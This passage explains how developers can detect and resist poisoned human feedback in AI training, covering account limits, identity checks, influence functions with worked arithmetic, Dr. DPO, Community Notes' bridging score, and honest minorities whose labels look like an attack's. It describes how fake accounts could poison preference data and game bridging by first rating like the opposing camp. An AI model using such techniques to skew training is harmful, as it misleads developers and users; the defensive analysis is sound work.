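Developers can also screen feedback before or after training on it. The simplest measure is a limit per account, like the one OpenAI set on prompts when it trained InstructGPT. A limit on ratings would keep one enthusiast from dominating the pool, as User M nearly did with Cobot. If a developer accepts at most five ratings per account on any subject, an attacker who needs 100 false ratings has to control 20 accounts. The limit doesn't stop an attacker who can open that many, and it also discards most of the ratings from a birdwatcher who has correctly marked down fifty wrong answers about a rare species.

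Identity checks, such as requiring a phone number or an official document, make each extra account more expensive. They don't stop an attacker who pays real people or takes over their accounts. They also exclude people who can't prove who they are and people who have good reason not to, such as someone who asks a chatbot about an illness or their own government.

If a model has already picked up a suspicious habit, the developer can try to trace it to particular labels. Retraining the model without each label in turn would take far too long, so an influence function estimates the result instead. If a model has adjustable numbers $\theta$, removing the example $z$ changes them by approximately

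$$\Delta\theta \approx H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z)$$

The gradient $\nabla \ell(z)$ measures how much the loss on the example changes when the model's parameters change slightly. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss over all the examples, and it measures how steeply that loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values.

Suppose 60 contributors prefer response A and 40 prefer B, and the model has one parameter, the gap between the two scores. After training, the gap is ln(60/40), or 0.405. Each label for B pulls the gap down with a strength of 0.6, and $H$ is 100 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 24. Removing one label for B should therefore widen the gap by 0.6/24 = 0.025. Retraining on the remaining 99 labels gives a gap of ln(60/39), or 0.431, an increase of about 0.025, which matches the estimate. The estimate is less accurate for groups of labels. If ten labels for B are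 removed, the estimated change is 0.25, while the real change is 0.29.

A developer can rank labels this way to find out whether a few accounts supplied most of the support for a false claim, even if those accounts spread their ratings over many prompts. For a large language model, the ranking is only approximate because $H$ is far too big to calculate exactly. The developer also can't tell from the scores which labels were honest, because all 40 labels for B have the same influence, regardless of who gave them and why.

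*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) uses influence functions to study Dr. DPO, a method that gives less weight to labels the model rates as unlikely. When all the false labels are on the same comparison, Dr. DPO's formula gives them as much weight as plain DPO does. This fits Yang and colleagues' tests, where Dr. DPO was about as far off as noise-corrected DPO when the attacker tried to steer training toward a chosen policy.

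A test before release is the last chance to catch an attack. It can reveal broad damage, such as a model that has started to obey harmful requests, but it can easily miss a narrow falsehood, as Hillel and colleagues' test of general knowledge showed. If users ask about a million subjects and the developer tests 10,000 of them at random, any given subject has a 1% chance of being included. Testing the subjects that have recently attracted unusual numbers of ratings would improve those odds. A test can also count an honest contribution as a mistake, if the official answer to a question is wrong and users have taught the model the right one.

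### Agreement between opposed groups

A developer can also require support from people who usually disagree. Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social network X, works this way. Users write short notes on posts that may be misleading, and other users rate how helpful the notes are. A note appears in public only if raters with different viewpoints find it helpful (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026, *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*).

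The system estimates this agreement by splitting each rating into several parts. In its basic form, the predicted rating of note $n$ by user $u$ is

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

The baseline $\mu$ is the same for all ratings, and $i_u$ is higher for users who rate every note generously. The product $f_u f_n$ captures viewpoint, and is positive if the user and the note lean the same way and negative if they lean in opposite directions. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's own helpfulness score, which determines whether the note appears.

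Suppose users fall into two camps, with $f_u$ at +1 in the first and −1 in the second. "Helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, and we set $\mu$ and $i_u$ to zero. Ninety users from the first camp find a note helpful and ten from the second do not. The average rating is 0.9, but the model fits the ratings with a helpfulness score of 0.5 and a viewpoint of 0.5 for the note. A second note, which 70% of each camp finds helpful, has a lower average of 0.7 but a higher helpfulness score, also 0.7.

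This makes it hard for one camp to win just by having more raters. Suppose each camp has 100 raters, and a note is approved by 90% of the friendly camp and 10% of the hostile one. If an attacker adds 100 fake accounts that rate like the friendly camp, the plain average rises from 0.50 to 0.67, but the helpfulness score rises only to about 0.53. If the same accounts first spend some time rating like the hostile camp and then approve the note, approval in that camp rises to 55% and the score to about 0.73. De and colleagues cite research by Truong and colleagues, which found that biased raters can manipulate the system.

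The rule also blocks true statements that one camp refuses to accept, and it does little for people whose concerns are unrelated to the main division. De and colleagues cite a study by Wack and colleagues, which found that notes tend to appear on subjects that are easier to check.

### What happened when an AI wrote the notes

In 2025, Li and colleagues proposed training note-writing models on the community's ratings. A model would earn a high reward for notes that both camps find helpful. This would make it harder for one camp to control the model, but it could also teach the model to favor vague notes that offend nobody over precise notes that one camp dislikes.

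X introduced a more limited arrangement in February 2026. When an experienced note writer flags a post, the language model Grok drafts a note, and contributors rate it and suggest changes. The system can then revise the note using their suggestions. Because the feedback changes only that note and not the model, the results show how people take part but not what training on their ratings would do.

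De and colleagues analysed all the data up to May 5, 2026, which included 19,146 versions of notes on 10,600 posts and 211,850 ratings and suggestions. The notes generally became more helpful through revision, though not with every new version. Factual corrections and added context were the most likely to make it into the next version, and opinions about policy rarely did. Notes improved most when a suggestion challenged the draft's main claim, especially if it came from one of the more active contributors.

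Even so, these notes reached helpful status less often than notes written by people or AI alone, and took longer to reach a verdict. De and colleagues identify low participation as a major reason. Each version received an average of about 11 ratings and suggestions combined, and the system needs at least five ratings before it can score a note. Most participants were experienced contributors. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the notes mostly covered posts that had no other notes and may have been harder to check. Still, it appears that a rule requiring broad agreement can leave many notes without a verdict when few people take part.

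### When a minority and an attacker give the same labels

Suppose a chatbot advises people with a rare illness to exercise more, and 200 users compare this advice with an answer that recommends rest. Twelve of them have the illness and choose rest because they know from experience that exercise makes it worse. The other 188 choose exercise because it is good advice for most people. Suppose instead that exercise is the right treatment, and that a company selling rest cures controls the twelve accounts. The developer sees 188 labels for exercise and 12 for rest in both cases, and the twelve accounts' other ratings may also be the same in both.

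A method that uses only the labels treats these two cases alike. A filter with a 90% chance of removing the company's labels has the same chance of removing the patients' labels. The 188 determine the median in both cases. Noise-corrected training with a flip rate of 6% treats all twelve labels as mistakes, and an influence function gives them the same scores in both cases. A rule that requires agreement between camps rejects the answer that recommends rest unless many of the other users change their minds.

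The number of honest groups a strict filter excludes depends on how common attacks are. If one in ten of the label clusters it flags comes from an attacker, a developer who discards them all excludes nine honest groups for every attack stopped. Keeping them all lets the attacks through. The better choice depends on how much harm each mistake does, which can't be determined from the labels.

Account information can help, but it can also mislead. Twelve accounts that joined on the same day look suspicious, but they might belong to patients who followed a link someone posted in a support forum. An identity check would expose one person behind twelve accounts, but not twelve real people the company had paid.

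The developer can check factual questions against evidence outside the pool, much as the Pac-Man agent used the game's points to help judge its teachers. Here, the developer could ask doctors or read medical studies, although a rare illness may have few of either. If the twelve users disagree with the rest about tone or politics, no such evidence exists, and the developer has to decide how much say a small group should have.
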